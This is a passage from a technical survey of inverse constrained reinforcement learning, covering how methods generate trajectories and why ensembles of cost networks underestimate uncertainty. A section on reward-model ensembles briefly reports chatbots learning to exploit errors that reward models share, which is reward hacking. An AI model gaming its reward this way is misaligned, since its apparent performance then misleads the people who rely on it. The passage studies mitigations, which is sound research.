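UAICRL trains two flow networks. In the expert network, the final state of each recorded expert trajectory has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. The nominal network uses the same rewards for the learner's own trajectories, and the method updates it every round. To generate a trajectory, the method starts from an initial state, samples actions in proportion to their flow and executes them. It adds trajectories from the expert network to the expert data with the label "feasible", and trajectories from the nominal network to the nominal data with the label "infeasible". Each label depends only on which network produced the trajectory, and the method never checks it.

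In the two-bridge example, the expert reaches the far bank by the upper bridge. A trajectory across the lion's bridge can end in the same recorded state, so the flow condition allows it too, and the method would label it feasible. The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires training trajectories that cover the state space broadly, and expert trajectories never enter the forbidden part.

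The "infeasible" label is also doubtful because a partly trained policy does many things that are allowed. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) instead uses positive-unlabelled learning, which treats unlabelled data as a mixture of feasible and infeasible examples. It notes that badly learned trajectories can harm the whole inference.

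Generated trajectories are not new observations of the expert, even if their labels are correct. A generated trajectory depends on the true constraint only through the recorded data, so it would not change an exact posterior that already includes those data. Treating it as independent evidence understates the variance. In the three-route example, one demonstration raises the probability that the tempting route is forbidden to 0.79. If the learner then counts two generated trajectories along the expert's route as demonstrations, the probability rises to 0.98, though the expert has acted only once. Two more demonstrations from the expert would justify the higher figure if the expert again avoided the tempting route. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* requests such additional demonstrations from chosen start and goal states.

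Generated trajectories can also add an assumption, much as a prior does, and Xu and Liu's case for them is best understood this way. Suppose two routes have the same reward and the expert takes the upper one twice. An unconstrained expert would do this a quarter of the time, so with even prior odds the posterior probability that the lower route is forbidden is 0.8, and a point estimate may forbid it. Adding one generated trajectory along the lower route, labelled feasible, reduces that probability to zero. This corrects the estimate if the lower route is in fact allowed, but otherwise it removes a real constraint.

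Xu and Liu report a favourable result on three seven-by-seven grids, where the agent can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells and many routes are equally short. In their cost maps, the 2021 point-estimate method forbids several open cells, while UAICRL mostly avoids this. The pictures also include generated trajectories that the small expert data set lacked. They conclude that this extra variety prevents redundant constraints and so reduces epistemic uncertainty.

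The maps look more accurate, but that is evidence about the point estimate, not the uncertainty. The comparison is between two complete methods, so the entropy bonus may have contributed to the improvement. Xu and Liu also do not report how many of the trajectories labelled feasible cross a truly forbidden cell, which is easy to count on a grid.

### Results with random dynamics

On the same three grids, with 1% of moves replaced by random ones, UAICRL's violation rates were 0.13, 0.09 and 0.34, against 0.35, 0.33 and 0.45 for VICRL. UAICRL also collected more reward than VICRL on all three, though BC2L collected slightly more than UAICRL on the second grid. When 0.1% of moves were random, UAICRL's violation rates were similar, at 0.09, 0.07 and 0.38, so most violations probably came from what the method had learned rather than from the random moves.

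UAICRL's policy learner handles randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) by predicting a distribution over the total future cost and keeping its conditional value at risk under the budget. At level 0.25, this risk measure is the average cost over the worst quarter of outcomes, and at level 0.95 it is the average over the worst 95%. For example, a policy with a total cost of 10 in one run out of ten and zero otherwise has a mean cost of 1, and its conditional value at risk is 4 at level 0.25 and 1.05 at level 0.95.

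Xu and Liu ran the five robot tasks from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and four seeds:

| Task | Risk level | Violation rate, VICRL | Violation rate, UAICRL | Feasible reward, VICRL | Feasible reward, UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 0.25 | 57% | 7% | 615 | 1,714 |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.25 | 91% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Blocked Ant | 0.95 | 37% | 42% | 642 | 1,314 |
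| Blocked Swimmer | 0.95 | 88% | 86% | 106 | 177 |
| Blocked Walker | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 92 | 400 |

UAICRL earned more reward on every task, but it substantially reduced violations only on the two tasks with a strict risk level. On the other three, the risk level was 0.95, which makes the risk measure almost the ordinary mean, and violation rates were about the same as VICRL's. Five tasks are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that the risk measure accounts for much of the improvement in safety. This fits another test, in which Xu and Liu gave every learner the true constraint, so none had to infer it. The risk-sensitive learner usually violated the constraint less often than PPO-Lagrange, the learner in VICRL, though it was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward.

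Xu and Liu also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the generated data, or without the risk measure, UAICRL still generally beat the baselines. The generated data clearly helped on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker but made little difference on Swimmer and Pendulum. They explain that a data set of fixed size covers less of a high-dimensional space, so extra data can help more. Half-Cheetah also had only 10 expert trajectories, compared with 50 for the other tasks.

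On the highway speed task, with noise on the driver's actions, UAICRL earned the most reward with a low violation rate. GACL broke the limit less often but drove too cautiously to earn much. The ranking was similar when the car had to respect both a speed and a distance limit. One argument for the risk measure is that human experts avoid risk, so a learner must too if it is to imitate them. But according to the instructions in the released code, the expert is trained with PPO-Lagrange, which limits only the average cost, so these experiments do not test the argument.

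The ablations are fair evidence that generated trajectories can improve a policy, but they do not show whether uncertainty about the constraint fell. Violation rates and rewards measure only the policy's performance, and Xu and Liu do not report the mutual information or the spread of the dropout draws for any run.

### Rollouts that beat the expert

The likelihood in ICRL treats a better-paid route that the expert did not take as evidence of a constraint. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to label generated trajectories in Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which needs no simulator and no unsafe data to learn the constraint. Its constraint network outputs a number c that is positive where behaviour is forbidden and zero or negative where it is allowed. The method creates forbidden examples as follows:

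1. It fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, to the expert's transitions.
2. It takes a window of 24 consecutive expert steps and creates 64 altered versions of the action sequence by adding random noise.
3. It runs the altered and the original actions through the dynamics model from the same starting state.
4. It adds up the discounted reward of each run, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step.
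5. It keeps an altered run only if its total exceeds that of the expert's own actions, and trains the average of c along that run to exceed a positive margin.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every run the filter keeps must break the constraint somewhere, assuming a perfect expert, an exact dynamics model and the exact value of the remaining steps. If a run earned more than the expert's actions and stayed within the constraint, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps and then continued in the best allowed way, so the expert's trajectory would not have been optimal.

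As with UAICRL, these runs are not new observations and would not change an exact posterior. But their labels follow from the known reward and the expert's choice, which is the evidence that the likelihood uses. The filter also discards routes with lower reward than the expert's, so it never labels the route of reward −3 forbidden merely because the expert avoided it.

A second loss uses the expert data directly and is based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If a small change to the expert's trajectory would have earned more reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. The loss penalises the network when its constraint does not balance the reward in this way, and when the constraint forbids demonstrated states. The exact conditions link all the time steps, but training on them produced infinite losses on two robots and very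 low rewards on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each step separately.

The experiments test the method on five robot tasks with ten seeds. The main baseline, ICSDICE, learns a constraint from a fixed data set, which includes trajectories that may violate it. The table shows the share of kept trajectories that actually violated the constraint, the share of states in the baseline's extra data that violated it, and the number of violating steps per 1,000 for the final policies.

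| Task | Kept runs that broke the constraint | Extra data that broke it | Violating steps, ICSDICE | Violating steps, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 100% | 23% | 88 | 3 |
| Ant with joint limit | 100% | 37% | 82 | 15 |
| Hopper | 92% | 55% | 111 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah | 95% | 49% | 83 | 54 |
| Walker with speed limit | 100% | 74% | 170 | 74 |

The labels are nearly always right for a run as a whole, but the paper does not compare the kept runs with those the filter rejected. The added noise has standard deviation 2 and actions must stay between −1 and 1, so about 62% of the altered action values end up at −1 or 1. Many runs with such extreme actions might break a joint speed limit whether or not they earn high reward. On the joint-limited Ant, every kept run already violates the constraint at its first step.

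The labels are less exact for individual states. On Half-Cheetah, none of the kept runs are past the constraint boundary after one step, and 83% are past it at the end. The loss raises the average of c over the whole run, so it can also raise c for the safe states visited before the boundary.

In an ablation of the training losses, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a network scored a forbidden state above an allowed one, where 50% is chance. Training on the generated runs alone gave the best average, 78%, but that network forbade every state in the test data. Training on the expert loss alone gave 56%, and the network usually allowed too many states. The full method averaged 75% and came closest to allowing the right share of states, though its ranking score ranged from 60% on Hopper to 99% on Half-Cheetah.

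Zhang and colleagues compared the learned map with the true one in four two-dimensional mazes. They marked the highest-scoring 15% of the learned map as forbidden, then divided its overlap with the true forbidden region by the combined area of the two. The average was 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

The method also depends heavily on the known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a network trained to predict reward values, violations rose on all five tasks; on the joint-limited Ant, they rose from 15 to 89 steps. Errors in the dynamics model are also a risk, because a filter that selects unusually good runs will also select ones that look good only because the model is wrong. CF-KKT returns a single constraint, and Zhang and colleagues leave uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics to future work.

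### Testing constraints with a diffusion model

In *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use generated trajectories to test candidate constraints. Their method, ExICL, collects many constraints that explain the demonstrations instead of choosing one. The usual test trains a policy under each candidate and checks whether the policy behaves like the expert, which takes too much computation for a large collection.

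ExICL replaces that training run with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Zhao and colleagues train it once on recorded trajectories from experts and non-experts. To test a constraint, they steer each denoising step towards trajectories with high reward and low cost under that constraint. If the result matches an expert trajectory, they add the constraint to the collection. If not, they update the constraint with the usual expert and nominal terms, using the generated trajectories as the nominal ones, and try again. A further term in the objective favours new constraints whose feasibilities differ from those of the constraints already in the collection.

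The learned constraints worked well for control. Across three simulated mazes, the average cost per run was at most 0.01, compared with up to 1.20 for ICSDICE. On a Half-Cheetah task with an obstacle, the policy scored 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. Zhao and colleagues took the 2,315 figure from an earlier paper. The two methods were about equal on Ant.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the collected constraints give similar, low costs to expert trajectories and very different costs to trajectories that break the true constraint. They explain that an expert trajectory's cost must stay below a threshold near zero, while a forbidden trajectory's cost can take any value above it. ExICL defines the cost as −log φ, so costs of 3 and 10 correspond to feasibilities of 0.05 and 0.00005. Two constraints that give these costs to the same trajectory differ in scale but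 agree that it is forbidden. This explanation is simpler than a posterior that is narrow where the expert went and wide elsewhere, although the pattern resembles one.

A collection could in principle represent real ambiguity. In the three-route example, some of its constraints would close only the tempting route, and others would also close the unattractive one. But the constraints have no probabilities, and the share that closes the unattractive route would depend on the term that rewards variety, not on a prior or a likelihood.

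## When does an ensemble of cost networks fail to disagree?

ExICL makes its constraints differ by design, while a cost ensemble relies on random initial weights to make its networks differ. The networks, often about five, are trained separately, and the spread of their outputs is used to measure uncertainty. This works if the outputs agree where the demonstrations determine the cost and differ elsewhere, but ordinary training can make them agree where no data justify it.

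### Building an ensemble and reading its spread

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a typical ensemble, though of policies rather than cost functions. Five networks learn to copy a demonstrator. Each starts from its own random weights and trains on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement and is the same size as the original set. (With 50 demonstrations, each network sees about 32 different ones.) Training runs for 2,000 passes without early stopping, so that every network fits its data but the networks still extrapolate differently. The learner then earns +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree. Disagreement is aᵀΣa, where a is the learner's action and Σ is the covariance of the five predicted actions, so an action of zero counts as certain however much the predictions differ.

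In a cost ensemble, each network k learns a cost c_k(s,a), and the variance at a state and action is

σ² = (1/K) Σₖ (c_k − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average of the K costs. For example, costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.26. VICRL's policy responds only to a mean, but an ensemble method can easily charge for the spread as well. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the mean plus k standard deviations, which is 0.56 here for k = 1. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest of its networks' estimates, which would be 0.8. Neither rule adds any margin where the networks agree.

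Five networks also give only a crude estimate of the spread. If each were an independent draw from a posterior that gives a place a 10% chance of being forbidden, all five would classify it as allowed 59% of the time, and all of 20 networks would do so 12% of the time.

### The argument over whether it is a posterior

Variational training tends to settle on one peak of the posterior, while separately trained networks can end up on different peaks. If the expert avoids a route with two stretches, A and B, one network may explain this by closing A and another by closing B, so the ensemble keeps both explanations. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning from fixed data sets, describes ensemble spread as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty, low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. It rescales the spread on the grounds that its scale depends on the task.

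Sceptics can reply that training optimises fit, and that nothing makes the number of networks on a peak proportional to its posterior probability. The larger problem is that the ensemble has no prior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept that bootstrapping approximates a posterior well as data accumulate, but point out that it has no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the data. If an agent has never seen a reward, every resampled data set contains only zeros, and the whole ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere.

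Expert demonstrations all carry the label "allowed", so resampling them cannot produce a member trained on a forbidden state. The regulariser that Anwar and colleagues use also pulls every member's feasibility towards 1. Unless the nominal trajectories supply contrary evidence, the members can all treat the whole space as allowed.

The random starting weights are then the only source of disagreement. *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses an ensemble of value estimates, calls it essential that the members' initial estimates span the full range of possible values. But training also has to preserve those differences.

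### Constraint learners rarely use one

No known cost ensemble learns a neural constraint from demonstrations. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe Bayesian, variational and data-generating methods for limited demonstrations, but no cost ensemble.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) train a cost classifier on segments of behaviour that an evaluator has labelled safe or unsafe. They considered using ensemble disagreement to choose which trajectories to label, but judged that training several networks would take too much computation. Their method instead requests labels for any trajectory with enough states that the evaluator has not been shown. It recognises previously shown states by a hash code, which is the same for a state and for one with every quantity doubled. With about 1,950 queries, this did better than choosing 2,000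 trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, though the comparison used only three seeds and did not include an ensemble.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) also uses a single cost network, which learns from an evaluator's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains one cost model on judgements of which chatbot answer is more harmful.

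The objection about computation is weaker for small cost networks. Li, Ruan and Geng's network has three layers of 64 units, and a complete run takes about five hours on one graphics card, so five independent runs would take about 25 hours. Most of that time is spent on the policy. Networks that share a policy would take much less time, but sharing also makes them agree, as explained below.

Ensembles are more common among safety critics, the networks that predict a policy's future cost when the environment reports each cost as it occurs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* trains four critics and takes their maximum, which it describes as a heuristic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains several critics on the same experience from different starting weights, but uses a lower bound on their cost estimates, so disagreement encourages the agent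 to explore. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) learns an unknown cost from observed violations, but it uses a neural ensemble for the dynamics and boosted decision trees for the cost. Safety critics are uncertain about how much cost will follow, so results from them don't show much about uncertainty over what counts as a violation.

### Weight decay erases the starting differences

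Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step to prevent overfitting. Its effect on an ensemble is easiest to see in the earlier linear example, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the demonstrations say nothing about w₁ + w₂. The data gradient in this uninformed direction is zero, and gradient descent with learning rate η and decay strength λ gives

(w₁ + w₂) after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × (w₁ + w₂) at the start.

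Without decay, each network keeps its random starting value at the undemonstrated input (1, 1), so the ensemble's spread there equals the spread of the starting weights. This spread is correct if those weights follow the prior. With decay, the spread vanishes. The table uses ηλ = 0.0001 and starting weights with variance 1.9, the prior variance in the earlier example.

| Training steps | Share of the starting spread left | Standard deviation of f at (1, 1) |
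|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

The exact posterior's standard deviation there is still 1.95, but every network's score has moved to zero, so they all predict a feasibility of 0.5. Weight decay is the usual way to give a network a Gaussian prior, but it uses the prior only to find the most probable set of weights. The linear model has only one such set, so every member converges to it.

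Deep networks do not have such cleanly separated directions, but an input that is zero throughout training, such as a sensor that never detects an obstacle, is an exact counterpart. The first-layer weights attached to it receive no data gradient, whatever the network's depth. Weight decay shrinks these weights in every member, so when the sensor finally responds, its signal has almost no effect on any member's output and the members still agree.

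Adam can make this decay faster. It rescales each weight's gradient to a roughly constant size, so if decay enters as a penalty in the loss, a weight with no other gradient moves towards zero by about η per step, whatever λ is. With η = 0.0001, a weight of 1 reaches zero in roughly 10,000 steps. Variants that apply the decay separately follow the table instead. Stopping early preserves some of the spread, but the width of the spread then depends on the number of training steps. VICRL's Beta distributions have the same fault.

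### Adding a fixed random function

Osband and colleagues' remedy gives every member a disagreement that training cannot remove. For each member k they

1. draw a random network p_k and freeze it,
2. create a noisy or resampled copy of the data,
3. train a second network f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits that copy.

Each ensemble member's prediction is the sum of a trained function f_k and a frozen function with arbitrary values. Where there are data, f_k learns to cancel those values. Elsewhere, the frozen functions keep the members' predictions different, unless the trained functions happen to generalise in a way that cancels them.

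For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that each member is an exact draw from the posterior. The proof needs Gaussian noise on the training targets and a decay strength equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. In the two-weight example, the frozen weights have variance 1.9 and the trained weights decay as before. After 50,000 steps, the variances of f across a large ensemble are:

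| Input | Exact posterior | Weight decay only | Weight decay and frozen random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), demonstrated | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1), undemonstrated | 3.80 | 0.0002 | 3.80 |

Weight decay still shrinks the trained weights in the uninformed direction, but it doesn't change the frozen ones. Without noise on the targets, the variance at the demonstrated input falls from 0.20 to 0.01, and the ensemble is overconfident where it has data.

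A related method pulls each network's weights towards their own random starting values instead of zero. This is also exact in the linear case, but Osband and colleagues found that it helped little or not at all in deep networks. They suggest that beliefs are easier to enforce on a network's few outputs than on its many weights.

Their experiments measure exploration. In one family of tasks, an agent moves through a grid of N rows, and only one of the 2ᴺ possible policies reaches the reward. Ensembles of 20 networks learned that policy on large grids only when they had frozen prior functions. On a harder version of the cart-pole task, where the pole starts hanging down, only the ensemble with frozen prior functions earned any positive reward. These results are indirect evidence for constraint learning, since a cautious robot avoids uncertain places instead of seeking them, but they are relevant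 because both uses need the ensemble to disagree there.

A constraint learner would also need a scale for the frozen functions. If their standard deviation before the sigmoid is about 2, the prior on feasibility is nearly flat. If it is 0.1, every member starts near 0.5. If it is 10, most members start with a feasibility near 0 (forbidden) or 1 (allowed) at any given place, at random.

### Saturated outputs look like agreement

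The sigmoid can also hide differences that do exist. It compresses large positive and negative scores, so the same disagreement between two networks produces very different spreads in cost:

| Scores of two networks | Standard deviation of the scores | Costs | Standard deviation of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.38 |
| −4 and −8 | 2 | 0.98 and 0.9997 | 0.009 |

Despite the small spread in the second row, the two networks give very different odds that the place is forbidden: 55 to 1 and about 3,000 to 1. Further evidence that the place is allowed would change the first network's cost much sooner than the second's. The small spread could still be defended, because a policy should avoid the place under either network.

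The compression is most harmful far from the data. ReLU networks eventually extrapolate linearly, and *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that their uncertainty estimates can be arbitrary for extreme inputs. Suppose two members' scores fall by 1 and by 2 per unit of distance from the demonstrations. Their costs differ by 0.15 at distance 1, by 0.02 at distance 4 and by 0.0003 at distance 8, although the gap between their scores grows from 1 to 8. Far from the data, only members whose scores have opposite signs still disagree noticeably in cost. Constraint training makes opposite signs less likely, because the nominal term lowers every member's score just outside the demonstrated region.

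Measuring the spread on the scores avoids the compression but introduces a different error. The nominal term's downward push on a score hardly weakens as the feasibility approaches zero, so a score can fall from −4 to −8 just because training continued. Part of the gap between two members may therefore reflect how long each member's policy visited a region before leaving it.

Other output layers behave differently. Chirra and colleagues round the cost to 0 or 1 at a probability of one half, so five members that put the probability of safety at 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 would all give a cost of zero. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth compared two designs for a single cost network. One clips a linear output to a fixed range, which in an ensemble would hide disagreement completely whenever all members exceed the limit.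 The other leaves large costs unlimited and penalises squared cost only on expert data. The unlimited design collected clearly more reward across the five robot tasks, and its slight increase in violations was not statistically significant.

That design should also suit an ensemble, because the penalty keeps the members' costs similar at demonstrated states and lets them differ elsewhere. Hugessen and colleagues report large differences between training runs in the policies' rewards and violations, but they did not compare the learned costs.

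### Members that learn from the same evidence

Resampling and random weights only produce independent errors if the members' errors have independent causes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens otherwise. They study language models that score other models' answers, but the algebra applies to cost networks. If J members each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the ensemble mean's error is

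σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

while the expected variance of the members around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. As ρ rises, the error grows and the visible disagreement shrinks. For five members:

| Error correlation ρ | Members' spread around their mean | Typical error of the mean | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89σ | 0.45σ | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.63σ | 0.77σ | 1.7 |
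| 0.9 | 0.28σ | 0.96σ | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of members is worth only two independent ones.

Analyzing the members' outputs cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error takes outside information, and a single stronger model is a poor source of it because its mistakes look exactly like an error the members share. The constraint-learning benchmark avoids this difficulty because its true constraints are known, so anyone who trained five cost networks on it could compute ρ directly.

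Cost networks in an ensemble could make the same error for several reasons. If they share one policy, they receive the same nominal trajectories. An early, clumsy policy can then lower the estimated feasibility of the route with reward −3 in every member, so the ensemble agrees, without evidence, that the route is forbidden. Adding a frozen random function to each member does not prevent this, because the nominal term keeps pushing the sum down whatever the frozen function is.

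Giving each member its own policy would help the ensemble disagree about the route with two stretches. A member whose frozen function already disfavours stretch A would mostly close A. Its policy would then stop crossing, and the training pressure to close B would fade. Another member would close B instead. If the members shared a policy that still crossed both stretches, every member would keep closing both. Separate policies would still be trained on the same reward and compared with the same demonstrations, so some correlation between members would remain.

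The labels can also cause the same error in every member. When an evaluator marks a long segment unsafe, Chirra and colleagues' training treats every state in it as unsafe, including the safe ones. Suppose a safe state appears in 10 segments marked safe and 30 marked unsafe. The best classifier gives it a 0.25 probability of being safe and rounds its cost to 1. That probability would vary by only about 0.07 across bootstrap samples, so practically every member would classify the state as unsafe.

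Li, Ruan and Geng's experiments suggest how large such errors can be. They ran Chirra and colleagues' method with labels for longer segments on three navigation tasks, using five seeds for each task. The learned costs averaged 78 to 90 per run, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 across seeds, while the true costs averaged 4 to 20. The separately trained networks' errors were therefore much larger than the differences between the networks. Each network scored its own policy, so these runs are only a rough stand-in for an ensemble.

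A standard preference model erred in the other direction. It learns costs from comparisons between trajectories, assuming that the probability of the safer one winning depends on the difference in cost. Real costs have a long tail because one collision often leads to more, and the model underestimated their average. The policies met the learned limits, but their true costs were 27 against a limit of 20, 42 against 35, and 51 against 40. In all three tasks, the excess was larger than the standard deviation across seeds. Li, Ruan and Geng corrected most of the bias by changing the loss so that unsafe trajectories receive higher costs, bringing the true costs to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. Averaging five copies of the original model would not have removed the bias.

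### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have tested ensembles more thoroughly on reward models, the networks that predict which of a chatbot's answers people prefer. Training the chatbot against such a model tends to produce answers that the model overrates, much as a robot's policy can lead it to places whose danger the cost network underrates.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimised against a cautious combination of them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two of their combination rules. One uses the variance between members to discount uncertain rewards, and the other takes the lowest score from any member. Coste and colleagues' title indicates that the ensembles reduced overoptimisation.

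Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members differed only in the random seed of the final training on human preferences. In the other, they also differed in the seed of the pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Both kinds beat single models, and those with different pretraining generalised better. Even so, the members of each ensemble had similar error patterns, and the chatbot still learned to exploit the errors they shared.

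Errors that the ensemble members share do more harm when an optimiser searches over many candidates. If it picks the best-scoring of 100 equally good candidates and the scoring errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a single model overrates the winner by about 2.5σ on average. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts this to 1.1σ, but if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average still overrates the winner by 2.4σ. A policy learner compares far more than 100 behaviours, so it can overrate its choice by more.

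Disagreement has also been a weak guide to what to label next. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the error. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) is somewhat more encouraging for control tasks. It found that different seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions, though diversity alone does not show that the spread matches the error. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward, and its proof that this gives a cautious estimate assumes that the uncertainty is well calibrated.

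Newer designs mostly aim to reduce the computation an ensemble needs. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including one large network with several small output layers, and ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared network. The adapters were less prone to exploitation than the separate output layers. In both designs, any errors in the shared network affect every member. Another design averages the weights of several reward models into one, which saves computation but leaves no separate predictions to compare.

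Ensembles of larger networks may disagree less simply because the networks are larger. If a large network's output behaves like an average over M nearly independent smaller networks, the variance between separately trained copies falls as 1/M. Making the network four times as large then halves the ensemble's standard deviation, even though the data and the real uncertainty are the same. This effect depends on how the starting weights scale with network size. It is probably minor for cost networks with a few layers of 64 units, but it would matter more for constraints built on large pretrained models.

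### Training members to differ

A more direct approach adds a term to the training loss that rewards members for disagreeing at chosen states away from the demonstrations. ExICL's term for varied constraints is a relative of this idea. In the linear example, suppose the reward is proportional to the variance of f at the undemonstrated input. Each member's distance from the ensemble mean in the uninformed direction then changes by a factor of

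1 − ηλ + ηκ

per step, where κ is proportional to the weight on the disagreement term. If κ is smaller than λ, the spread still shrinks to nothing, only more slowly. If κ is larger, the spread grows without limit. With ηλ = 0.0001 and κ twice λ, it grows about 150-fold in 50,000 steps. The designer therefore has to cap the disagreement, and the cap determines the width of the ensemble. A frozen random function, by contrast, has a width that the designer sets once, as a prior, and that the data then reduce.

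The term also acts only at the states where it is evaluated, and these are hard to choose in a high-dimensional robot task. If the training states include both routes, the term pushes members apart on the tempting route (reward 2), which the demonstrations show to be forbidden, as well as on the unattractive one (reward −3), which they leave undecided. The likelihood then has to pull the members back together on the tempting route, so the weight on disagreement must be small enough for a few demonstrations to outweigh it.
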